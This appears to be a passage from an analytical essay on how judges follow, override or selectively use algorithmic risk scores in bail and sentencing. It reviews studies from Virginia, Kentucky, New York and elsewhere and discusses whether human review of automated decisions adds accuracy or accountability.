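Among people without the tick, judges diverted Black defendants about 3 percentage points less often than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Judges diverted only 16% of people without the tick, so this gap is large in relative terms. Among people with the tick, the 2019 version of the study found no statistically significant gap.

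The score had already put Black defendants at a disadvantage. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get the tick than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores, although employment and marital status have nothing to do with guilt.

Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that adopting the score widened racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, although their data could not exclude a relative increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the score was introduced. Among the half of judges whose sentences responded most to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' after the score arrived, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly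 because these judges were more lenient with white defendants who had high scores. Stevenson and Doleac call this result a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, since judges who respond strongly to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

A second study of Virginia also found a racial gap among low-risk defendants. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), the business professor Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. When judges had the AI's advice, low-risk offenders were more likely to avoid jail and prison, by 16% for drug offences, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, because defendants with high risk scores fared worse.

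When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges declined it disproportionately often for Black offenders. Tulane University reports that Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar offenders to receive an alternative, and that their jail terms averaged a month longer. The 6% could be a relative difference or percentage points, which matters because judges follow the advice less than half the time. By 2021 Stevenson and Doleac seem to have moved closer to this view, since the abstract in Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) mentions racial disparities in both the score and its application. The two studies agree on the direction of the gap, but its size and the defendants it affects most are less certain.

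Kentucky judges departed from their advice in a similar pattern. After the state's 2011 reform, the advice was to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) and later work, Albright found that judges set this advice aside more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Albright (2023) found that the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew after the reform.

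A gap like this can arise even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a tool recommends release for 800 white and 200 Black defendants in one county, where judges follow its advice 60% of the time regardless of race. In the next county, it recommends release for 200 white and 800 Black defendants, and judges follow its advice 30% of the time, again regardless of race. Across both counties, 54% of the white defendants but only 36% of the Black defendants are released as recommended. Researchers have found that disparities increased after courts adopted bail tools, including Kentucky's, and Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of that increase to regional differences of this kind. Training individual judges to notice their biases would do little about that part of the gap, so it would help more to persuade judges in the reluctant counties to follow the advice.

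### New York City, 2021 to 2023

New York City's tool recommends leniency far more often than the city's judges grant it. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) analysed 251,917 bail decisions in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. The tool scores each defendant from 0 to 25, with a higher score meaning they are more likely to attend court. It recommends release on recognizance (unconditional release on a promise to return) for most people and recommends against it for others. For a small middle group, it advises judges to consider all options.

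| Most serious charge | Tool advised unconditional release | Judge followed advice to release unconditionally | Judge followed advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

Most of the 96% agreement with advice against release would occur even if judges did not defer to that advice. Judges released only 25% of all people charged with violent felonies unconditionally, so the decisions of a judge who never opened the report would match the advice about 75% of the time. The rest of the agreement could come from reading the report, or from noticing the same missed court dates that lower the score.

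Judges unconditionally released only 39% of people charged with violent felonies who had a perfect score of 25, even though an earlier validation study had found that 96% of released people with that score attended every court date. A violent charge is a poor reason to reject the tool's advice about whether a defendant will return to court. People charged with violent felonies are more likely to return than people facing other charges, according to research that Goh and colleagues cite, and the tool already requires a better score from them before it recommends release.

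The tool's recommendations hardly differed by race. Among people charged with violent felonies, it advised unconditional release for 78% of Black, 78% of Hispanic and 77% of white defendants. But when it gave that advice in these cases, judges followed it for 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. They set bail or ordered detention for 44%, 39% and 29% respectively, and most of the others got supervised release.

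When Goh and colleagues account for borough, charge, criminal history, housing and other recorded differences, the gap between Black and white defendants shrinks from 17 points to 9 for unconditional release and from 15 to 6 for bail and detention. They note that the remaining gaps need not mean overt racial bias, because judges may rely on facts correlated with race that they wrongly believe predict missed court dates. The data also grouped charges crudely, with robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping in one category, so some of the remaining gap could reflect differences in the alleged crimes.

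Goh and colleagues argue that judges gave too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already includes. A judge who reads "low risk despite two old warrants" and then refuses release because of the warrants is counting them twice. This criticism is mostly fair but slightly overstated. The advice to release covers every score from 19 to 25, and people near the bottom of that range miss court more often than people at the top. A judge who is somewhat more careful with them is using information that the one-line advice leaves out. Releasing only 17% of those charged with violent felonies who scored between 19 and 22 is harder to defend, because the legal question is whether they will return to court.

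How often judges followed the advice also varied widely with where the police made the arrest. For nonviolent felonies, judges followed advice to release defendants unconditionally in 72% of cases in the Bronx and in about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In Queens the rate fell from 50% to 40% between 2021 and 2023. Local prosecutors' policies may explain part of this variation, since judges also hear prosecutors' requests for bail.

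Goh and colleagues cannot show that judges set the advice aside on purpose, because they do not know how often judges looked at it. A judge who never reads the report will still make some decisions that go against it. The result for the defendant is the same either way, but anyone hoping to change it needs a different remedy for judges who ignore the report than for judges who read it and disagree.

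### How judges explain their choices

Interviews can reveal reasons that court records omit, although judges may not know or admit all of their reasons. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges handling bail hearings in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The hearings typically lasted about five minutes.

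A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old man who had a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched a public defender cite a low score to argue for the release of a defendant who had allegedly used a gun with an extended magazine. Judge Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. Both reasons for setting the score aside might be good ones in a state where the judge must consider public safety, but in each case the judge's own view of the crime determined whether the score counted.

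Other judges described using the score to defend a decision. Judge Hall said that when a victim wants someone locked up, the score can serve "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". Judges began most of the hearings Esthappan observed by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, they would say "despite the" score and give a brief moral assessment of the case.

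Publicity gave judges a reason to err on the side of detention. Judges in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Esthappan also cites evidence that after a salient event, such as another released defendant's arrest for a violent crime, judges more often impose harsher conditions than the tool advises. This is a clear case of selective use, because another person's crime is not evidence about the defendant in court.

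Esthappan concludes that judges selectively used scores to legitimize punitive decisions. But the interviews also include a case in which Judge Hall used the score to resist a demand for detention. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure effects on release. Albright's data from Kentucky suggest that advice can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient.

Virginia has a separate risk score for sex offenders, which can only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. The score ranks offenders without giving their chance of reoffending, so judges can hardly have learned from it that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac think judges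 were more lenient because they could point to a low score as a second opinion if anything went wrong. Several judges gave them this explanation, either unprompted or in discussion.

Whether a judge defers to a score or examines it may depend on how much time he has rather than on strategy. Judge Brown told Esthappan that the score was most useful when he had just run into court without time to read the file and could jump to the section with the number. With more time, he would look for the reasons behind a high score and decide whether he agreed.

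For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool, which they considered unhelpful. They ignored it less out of fear of automation than because of local habits and the way the information reached them. Judges who ignore a tool aren't rubber-stamping its scores, but they also can't use it to correct their own mistakes.

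### Changes before the judge sees the advice

Some departures happen before the hearing, where judges cannot notice them. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work on bail decisions, most of them in Virginia, and shadowed pretrial officers. These officers interview defendants in jail, fill in the risk factors and send the court a report. Virginia's bail tool is separate from its sentencing score. Officers may formally override the bail tool's advice if they write down why, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15% of cases.

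Officers can also get around a score less openly, by changing the answers it is based on. One officer described going back to the answers on employment and drug abuse when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, to "play with it and change it" and see whether the recommendation changed. He sometimes kept the change if he thought it was legitimate. The definitions are loose enough to allow this. At one agency, an officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment and a colleague required 30, so the same defendant could get a different score depending on who interviewed him.

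Officers had mixed motives. One recommended against releasing homeless heroin users because she expected them to overdose, which is humane but does not bear on whether they will return to court or be arrested again. Another always recommended against bond for people accused of rape, so that nobody could blame his agency if a released defendant attacked someone. He preferred to let the judge override him. But the judge might fear the blame for rejecting his recommendation, and the defendant would then stay in jail although neither of them had concluded that he should.

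A defendant may also never receive a score. Officers told Riley that jail staff sometimes falsely reported that a defendant had declined the interview, apparently to avoid arranging it. A public defender said the court could then hold the missing score against the defendant.

These practices make agreement rates even less informative. If an officer alters an answer to get the advice he wants and the judge follows it, she will be recorded as agreeing with the algorithm when she actually agreed with the officer. She can question a formal override because it is documented, but an altered answer looks like any other fact in the file. Kentucky partly standardises the process by calculating scores in state-run call centres with a tool that needs no interview, though its officers can still influence judges through their written reports.

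### Deciding the case without checking the advice

In selective use, the judge makes the decision and may use the score to justify it, which is more like the opposite of rubber-stamping someone else's decision. Suppose a judge decides from the police report and then cites the score whenever it agrees with her. She would cite it in a large share of her cases without it changing any of her decisions.

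A judge who rejects a tool's advice in every case of one kind exercises real power, but she may provide no check on the tool. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, and 20 of those recommendations are wrong. Thirty of the 100 are gun cases, and the judge refuses release in all of them. If guns have nothing to do with which recommendations are wrong, she will on average reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones and 24 of the 80 right ones. Her detection rate is 30%, the same as her rate of rejecting good advice, so her approvals are nominal, even though she would not look like a rubber stamp to someone watching her court.

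Automatic approval and selective use call for different safeguards. An officer who signs whatever the software proposes needs time and independent information. A judge who follows advice only when it suits her may already have both, and more of either will not help if she consults the score after deciding. It would help more to compare the defendants for whom she followed the same advice with those for whom she set it aside, because that could reveal a pattern she has not noticed.

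### Departures that follow the law's other aims

Defenders of judicial discretion can reply that much of this selective use is part of a judge's job. A risk score estimates only the chance of reoffending, while the law often requires judges to weigh other factors too. A judge who strictly followed Virginia's score would have locked up many more people under 23, and the legislature could have made the score's advice binding if it wanted that result. Judges who resisted were arguably correcting a policy that treated immaturity only as a danger.

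The reply is convincing about youth, and it even suggests that judges should sometimes have departed more. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* points out that youth can count for or against a defendant, and that judges who do not know how a score uses age may contradict their own reasoning. Virginia's cover sheet showed only the tick, so judges had to turn to the worksheets to find the points. A judge who believed that youth deserved mercy could have treated a missing tick as a warning without realising that it was missing because of the defendant's age.

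In New York the reply is weaker but still has some force. State law does not let judges set bail because they think someone is dangerous, but it does list many factors they must consider. Since 2022 these have included, in every case, a history of using or possessing firearms and an allegation of serious harm. Judges followed advice to release unconditionally in 48% of violent felony cases involving assault, but in only 11% of those involving firearms or other weapons. This pattern is backwards as a forecast of court attendance, because defendants facing weapons charges are more likely to attend, other things being equal. It is at least understandable as a reading of a muddled statute, and it could be entirely proper in a state that allows detention for public safety.

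No legitimate aim justifies favouring white defendants over Black defendants who are otherwise alike. Some of the measured gaps may come from facts that the researchers could not see, or from differences between counties, but people who argue that judges depart from the scores for legitimate reasons cannot assume so. Their argument also does not justify detaining someone because of recent news coverage. Even good motives would not show that judges' departures predict misconduct better than the tool does.

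Written reasons for following or rejecting the advice would make justified departures easier to recognise, but only if they were specific. In Kentucky, the words "flight risk" were enough for an override, but they only restate the question that the score was supposed to help answer.

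## Whether human overrides improve on the recommendation

A judge who overrides a recommendation has made her own decision, but it may be a worse one than the tool's. Suppose a tool advises release for 100 defendants, and 20 of them would miss court or commit a new offence if the judge released everyone. She follows the advice for 80 people and detains the other 20. The result depends on which 20 she picks:

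| How the judge picks the 20 | Detained who would have failed | Detained who would have complied | Failures among the 80 released | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| By taking the tool's 20 highest scores | 6 | 14 | 14 | 17.5% |
| With skill | 8 | 12 | 12 | 15% |

The agreement rate is 80% in every row. The judge who overrides at random rejects a fifth of the wrong recommendations and a fifth of the right ones, so her approvals are entirely nominal despite her 20 overrides. The skilled judge rejects 40% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones.

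The 6 in the middle row is an assumption, but a fair comparison needs a row like it. Anyone can prevent more failures by detaining more people, so a judge improves on the tool only if she prevents more failures than it would by detaining the same number.

### The missing outcomes of detained defendants

Court records would show that the skilled judge released 80 people and that 12 of them failed, but not what the 20 detained people would have done if released. A judge who chose at random whom to release from a safer group, in which 15 of the 100 would have failed, could have produced the same record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

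Detained people may not have behaved like released people with the same criminal history. A judge may have detained someone because of a threat he made, which the tool's data leave out, and that person would then be more dangerous than a released person with the same history. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used records from one American city to test two extreme assumptions, that every detained person would have complied if released or that every one would have failed. Across that range, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%.

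Random assignment of cases narrows this range a great deal. If a court hands out cases by rota, strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. Suppose that 14% of released defendants fail under judges who release 70%, 16% under judges who release 80%, and 18% under judges who release 90%. Extending this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone gives a failure rate of 20% for the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained.

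Researchers can find the tool's result in the same way. They take only the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores, compare how different judges treated them, and extend that line to full release. If it reaches 17.5%, that is the failure rate the tool would have produced by releasing 80%. For each judge $j$, Angelova and colleagues then calculate

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the failure rate among the people the judge released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the tool's estimated rate at the same level of release. A positive number means that the judge did worse. The comparison doesn't penalise a judge for being strict or lenient overall, only for choosing the wrong people. Its weak point is the last stretch of the line, where few judges or none supply any data.

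### Sixty-two bail judges

The city, which the researchers describe only as large and mid-Atlantic, used its own points-based tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, which the court assigned to 62 judges almost at random within each shift. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6 and advised detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The tool did influence them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

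Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. On average, the share of people they released who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or were arrested again. If the tool had chosen the 83, about 11 would have.

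The estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection is uncertain. It depends on another estimate, that 14.7% of all defendants would have failed if the court had released everyone. Of those the court did release, 15.9% failed. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have failed, a lower rate than among those released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. With the usual margin of error, the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, so the judges may have done slightly better than chance or considerably worse.

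The comparison with the tool is more certain. The 2.4-point estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and the researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they extrapolated less and used worst-case and best-case bounds for the rest, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the tool.

Some of the bad choices may reflect who could pay bail rather than whom the judges meant to detain. The study counts a defendant as detained if he could not pay the bail the judge set. A judge who sets the same bail for two men may intend to release both, but only the one who can pay goes home. If he is the riskier of the two, the result will look like a mistake in the data, even though the judge never chose between them.

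### What the better judges do differently

The differences between judges partly persisted over time. After correcting for statistical noise, Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first half of her cases and her performance in the second half.

Because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise, they had to study the better judges using a looser group than the 10% who beat the tool. They called a judge high-skill if the probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90%. On average, this group's failure rates were 1.5 points lower than the tool's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points higher. The overall average was 2.4 points higher, so the high-skill group must have handled roughly a fifth of the cases.

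The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group someone was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The groups differed mostly in how they used facts that the tool leaves out. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before a short video hearing, so the researchers knew roughly what information the judges had. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither predicted failure well. They were also more willing to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict failure. In the notation used earlier, high-skill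 judges added useful information ($U$) and low-skill judges added mostly noise ($\varepsilon$).

Low-skill judges also released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates did not change detectably. Across all judges, the failure rate among released defendants barely changed after such cases, so the additional people detained do not seem to have been riskier than those released.

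At the same risk score, low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than high-skill judges. High-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford, and less on race and other demographic characteristics.

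The better judges may owe some of their results to the conditions they set, as well as to better forecasting. If treatment or supervision helps people return to court, a judge who orders it will have a lower failure rate than her colleagues even if she releases exactly the same people. A tool that only sorts defendants into release and detention couldn't reproduce that effect, and neither could training judges to predict better.

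### Simulated gains from an algorithm in 2018

In the best-known earlier comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, the model could have reduced the crime rate, which the study measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9%. A court could not achieve both reductions in full, because both depend on the same improvement in ranking defendants by risk.

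Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences between strict and lenient judges to fill in missing outcomes. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tested several assumptions about what the judges might have seen. Because the judges had a narrow legal task, it was fairer to treat each decision as a forecast.

The simulations suggest that stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also tended to make the mistake of releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. Such a model applies their usual habits to every case and leaves out day-to-day variation.

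Angelova and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the result depended on the judge's skill. Low-skill judges did worse than a model of their own habits, as in the 2018 study, while high-skill judges did better than theirs. At least some of the high-skill judges' apparent inconsistency was useful judgement about individual cases.

The software also does not need to be very sophisticated. In the mid-Atlantic city, a model built on Kleinberg and colleagues' method beat the simple points system by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the tool's advantage over the average judge therefore seems to come from applying a reasonable rule consistently.

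Rambachan later reanalysed the 2018 data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in prediction. An algorithm improved outcomes when it replaced those judges' decisions in the cases where they made such errors. Whether replacing every human decision improved outcomes depended on how one weighs release against crime. The 20% is a minimum, so it is compatible with the much higher share that Angelova and colleagues reported for a different court.

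### When the tool alone did worse

In Dane County, where a trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA report, the comparison instead favoured the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA's recommendation in every case. No case in the trial was decided by the PSA alone, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, they found that always following the recommendation would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, without clearly preventing more crime.

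Whether the judge is preferable to the tool depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for new crimes, the data favour the judge if one unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these values, the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not favour the tool at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

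The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge demanded it from 25%. A tool that recommends cash bail for many more people will almost automatically produce more unnecessary orders, especially where only about a quarter of defendants are arrested again. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by making the tool release the same share of people as each judge. The Dane County result may therefore reflect the cut-offs behind the county's recommendations more than any weakness in the PSA's ranking, and a court could change those cut-offs while keeping the ranking.

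The Dane County judge also had more information, including the police account and whatever the lawyers added, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly read one report. The Dane County analysis covers only one judge, who may simply have been good at the job.

A judge can do better than the tool overall without knowing when to reject its advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and those where it recommended a signature bond. They found no significant improvement in either group when the judge could see the recommendation, and concluded that the judge did not necessarily override it correctly. The best rule they could find was to show the recommendation only for people with high scores and a violence flag, which would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

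They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but a better model given the same few facts would still have no access to what the lawyers said.

### What happens when judges follow advice more often

If most judges make worse decisions than the tool, courts could try to make them follow it more often. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, compared judges who already differ in how often they follow the tool. When it recommended release, 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's district, age and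 former occupation helped predict how often the judge followed it, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate. Recidivism rates did not differ between the two groups. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the advice more.

RAND compared recidivism among all the defendants assigned to each kind of judge, not just those who were released. Comparing only released defendants could hide additional crime. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants, and one releases 60 while the other releases 20. If 15% of the released people reoffend in both groups, the first judge's releases lead to 9 new offences and the second's to 3, even though the rates are equal. RAND found that the more lenient judges released far more people without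 a detectable rise in crime. This may be because the extra people released were low-risk, or because detention only postponed some offences or led to new ones by causing people to lose their jobs and homes.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who rarely follow the advice did so more often, courts could release more people with no impact on public safety. This conclusion is reasonable for recommendations to release, and it fits the mid-Atlantic data, in which judges with higher release rates did not have higher failure rates. It does not justify following recommendations to detain. A court that made both kinds of recommendation binding could impose the unnecessary cash bail that Ben-Michael and colleagues found in their simulation.

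Recommendations to detain are also wrong about most individuals, in that most would comply if released. Angelova and colleagues' figures imply that about 29% of the people whom judges released against the tool's advice missed court or got into trouble, compared with about 14% of those released in line with it, so the score did identify a riskier group. Judges chose whom to release, so the people they detained may have been riskier than those they released.

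### Limits on overrides, written reasons and feedback

The simplest way to limit overrides is to cap their number, as the 15% guideline for Virginia's pretrial officers does. But a cap treats good and bad judges alike. High-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool about as often as the others, so the number of overrides is almost no guide to their quality.

Ideally, a court would restrict only the judges who do worse than the tool, but this would have only a small advantage over restricting every judge. If all 62 judges had followed the tool's ranking at their existing release rates, the average failure rate would have fallen by 2.4 points. Exempting the high-skill group would have increased that reduction to roughly 2.7 points, going by the group averages. The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to determine whose discretion to remove. The existence of a skilled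 minority is therefore a weak argument against limits in that court, though it is a good reason to find out what those judges know.

The evidence better supports limiting overrides in one direction only. For example, a court could let judges release people freely but require a second judge to confirm any detention that goes against advice to release. Most American courts could not go much further at present, because they generally cannot require judges to follow the recommendation. *Judging Risk* points out that criminal justice also lacks the detailed regulations found in other areas of law, including standards for reviewing how a judge used an assessment. Its proposals include giving the decision more structure.

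Written reasons would be more useful if courts tested them against outcomes. Suppose a judge often writes "no telephone number" when she detains people. Her colleagues will have released similar people without telephones. If cases are assigned at random, the court can check whether those people failed more often than others released with the same score. The court can add telephone access to the tool if they did, and the judge can stop detaining people for that reason if they did not. Angelova and colleagues also suggest building the better judges' information into the algorithm.

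They also suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to fail. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that seeing the correct answer after each case can help people assess both their own accuracy and the AI's. Laboratory work supports this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that ordinary people predicted reoffending relatively well in an experiment that gave them immediate feedback, and considerably worse in studies that did not.

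A bail judge can't get that kind of feedback, because a wrongful detention produces no failure for her to hear about. If the court told her only about released people who committed crimes, she might learn to detain more people instead of choosing better whom to detain. The court should at least tell her about the released people who complied, too. It could also tell her how defendants like those she detains behaved when her colleagues released them.

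### Explanations that judges ignored

Another idea is to help judges recognise bad advice by explaining how the tool reached it. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested this with eight sitting judges from two states, who all already used the PSA. In video interviews of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding cases based on real Iowa records, with invented names and demographic details. They chose a release option after seeing the recommendation. The researchers then showed them an explanation and asked whether they wanted to change their decision.

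The explanations were counterfactual, in that each described a single change to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. One might be that the tool would have advised lighter conditions if the defendant had one fewer prior conviction. This can show a judge that the advice depends on a single entry, and she could then ask what the conviction was for or check that it belongs to the defendant.

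The judges did neither. At first they thought the hypothetical changes were real updates to the defendant's record, even though they had received a tutorial and answered practice questions. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations because they felt they had to decide on the actual defendant. The researchers coached the second group of four judges on how to use the information, but those judges ignored it too.

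Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Judges often reason about what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but here the hypothetical was about the software. Eight judges are too few to establish this, though their reactions were very consistent. A plainer format might work better, such as a note beside the score saying that it depends heavily on one conviction, which the judge should verify. Yacoby and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

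### Prediction is only part of the task

All these comparisons count a decision as better if it leads to fewer missed court dates or new arrests. Judges can object that preventing these is only part of their job. The judges Esthappan interviewed also had to get through heavy caseloads, impose the least restrictive conditions and answer to the public.

The objection is weakest in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allowed bail judges to consider a fact only if it bore on the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges had other aims. When they weighted each failure by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. When they split cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities than the tool, so a concern for fairness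 does not seem to explain the others' poor results.

These checks cannot cover every humane reason. Suppose a judge releases a mother of three with a 25% chance of missing court and detains a man with no dependants whose chance is 20%. This would be a poor choice by the study's measure, because releasing the man instead would lower the failure rate. Many people would approve of it, regardless of the bail statute. Kleinberg and colleagues still found simulated gains after allowing for judges who favour employed or married defendants, which suggests that such sympathy accounts for only part of the gap.

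Comparing decisions at a fixed release rate also doesn't test whether that rate is right. The skilled judge in the opening example prevents 8 failures but also detains 12 people who would have complied. She chooses which 20 people to detain better than the tool does, but detaining nobody might have been better if most of the failures would have been missed court dates.

The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of discretion is hard to measure there. Outcome data could show that lenient overrides lead to more reoffending, but not that the overrides are mistakes.

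## Does reserving a decision for a human still mean anything?

A sceptic could argue that reserving a decision for a human means very little:

1. Reserving a decision for a human is worth only what the human's judgement adds.
2. A human who ratifies the software's choice adds nothing.
3. High volume, time pressure and trust in the machine turn reserved decisions into ratification.
4. So reserving a decision for a human is worth little.

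The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 2 is the easiest to accept, at least if "adds nothing" means that the approval doesn't make outcomes any better. As before, $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and $d$ and $f$ are the shares of wrong and right ones that the reviewer refuses. If refusing a wrong recommendation prevents harm $H$ and refusing a right one costs $C$, the average benefit of reviewing a recommendation is

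$$V = e\,d\,H - (1-e)\,f\,C$$

Someone who signs everything has $d = f = 0$, so the benefit is zero. Refusing at random helps only if the average recommendation does more harm than good, and in that case it would be better to turn the software off.

But most reviewers probably catch something, and a poor check can be much better than none. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a Michigan program called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the accusations it made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The staff probably got cases with better evidence, because if the two groups of cases had been alike, they would have had to reject at least 94% of the wrong accusations, far better than reviewers do in experiments. Even so, after a class-action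 lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

### Someone to hold responsible

Premise 1 leaves out benefits other than accuracy. A reviewer who never catches an error may still give the victims someone to hold responsible. As Davit Khachatryan points out in an essay on the laws of war, an algorithm has no legal personality and cannot go on trial.

Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold the human responsible if that person had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An approval needs nearly the same conditions to be a real decision, so this benefit is weakest in the cases that worry the sceptic. Some of it remains even then, because an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and who could open the evidence but signs without looking, can fairly be asked to defend that choice.

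When the person has little control, blaming them may mostly protect others. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber disabled that feature whenever its own software was driving. Video showed the driver glancing down, so she was not blameless, but Uber had built a system that depended on her attention.

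Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control of the steering by accident. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

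Operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a highly publicised accident.

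The Minab school strike only partly fits this pattern. Early coverage mostly cleared the software and blamed people, as Elish would predict, but it did not single out an operator. The approving officer is anonymous and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so no individual has yet been publicly blamed. That could change if the inquiry's findings focus on one analyst or commander.

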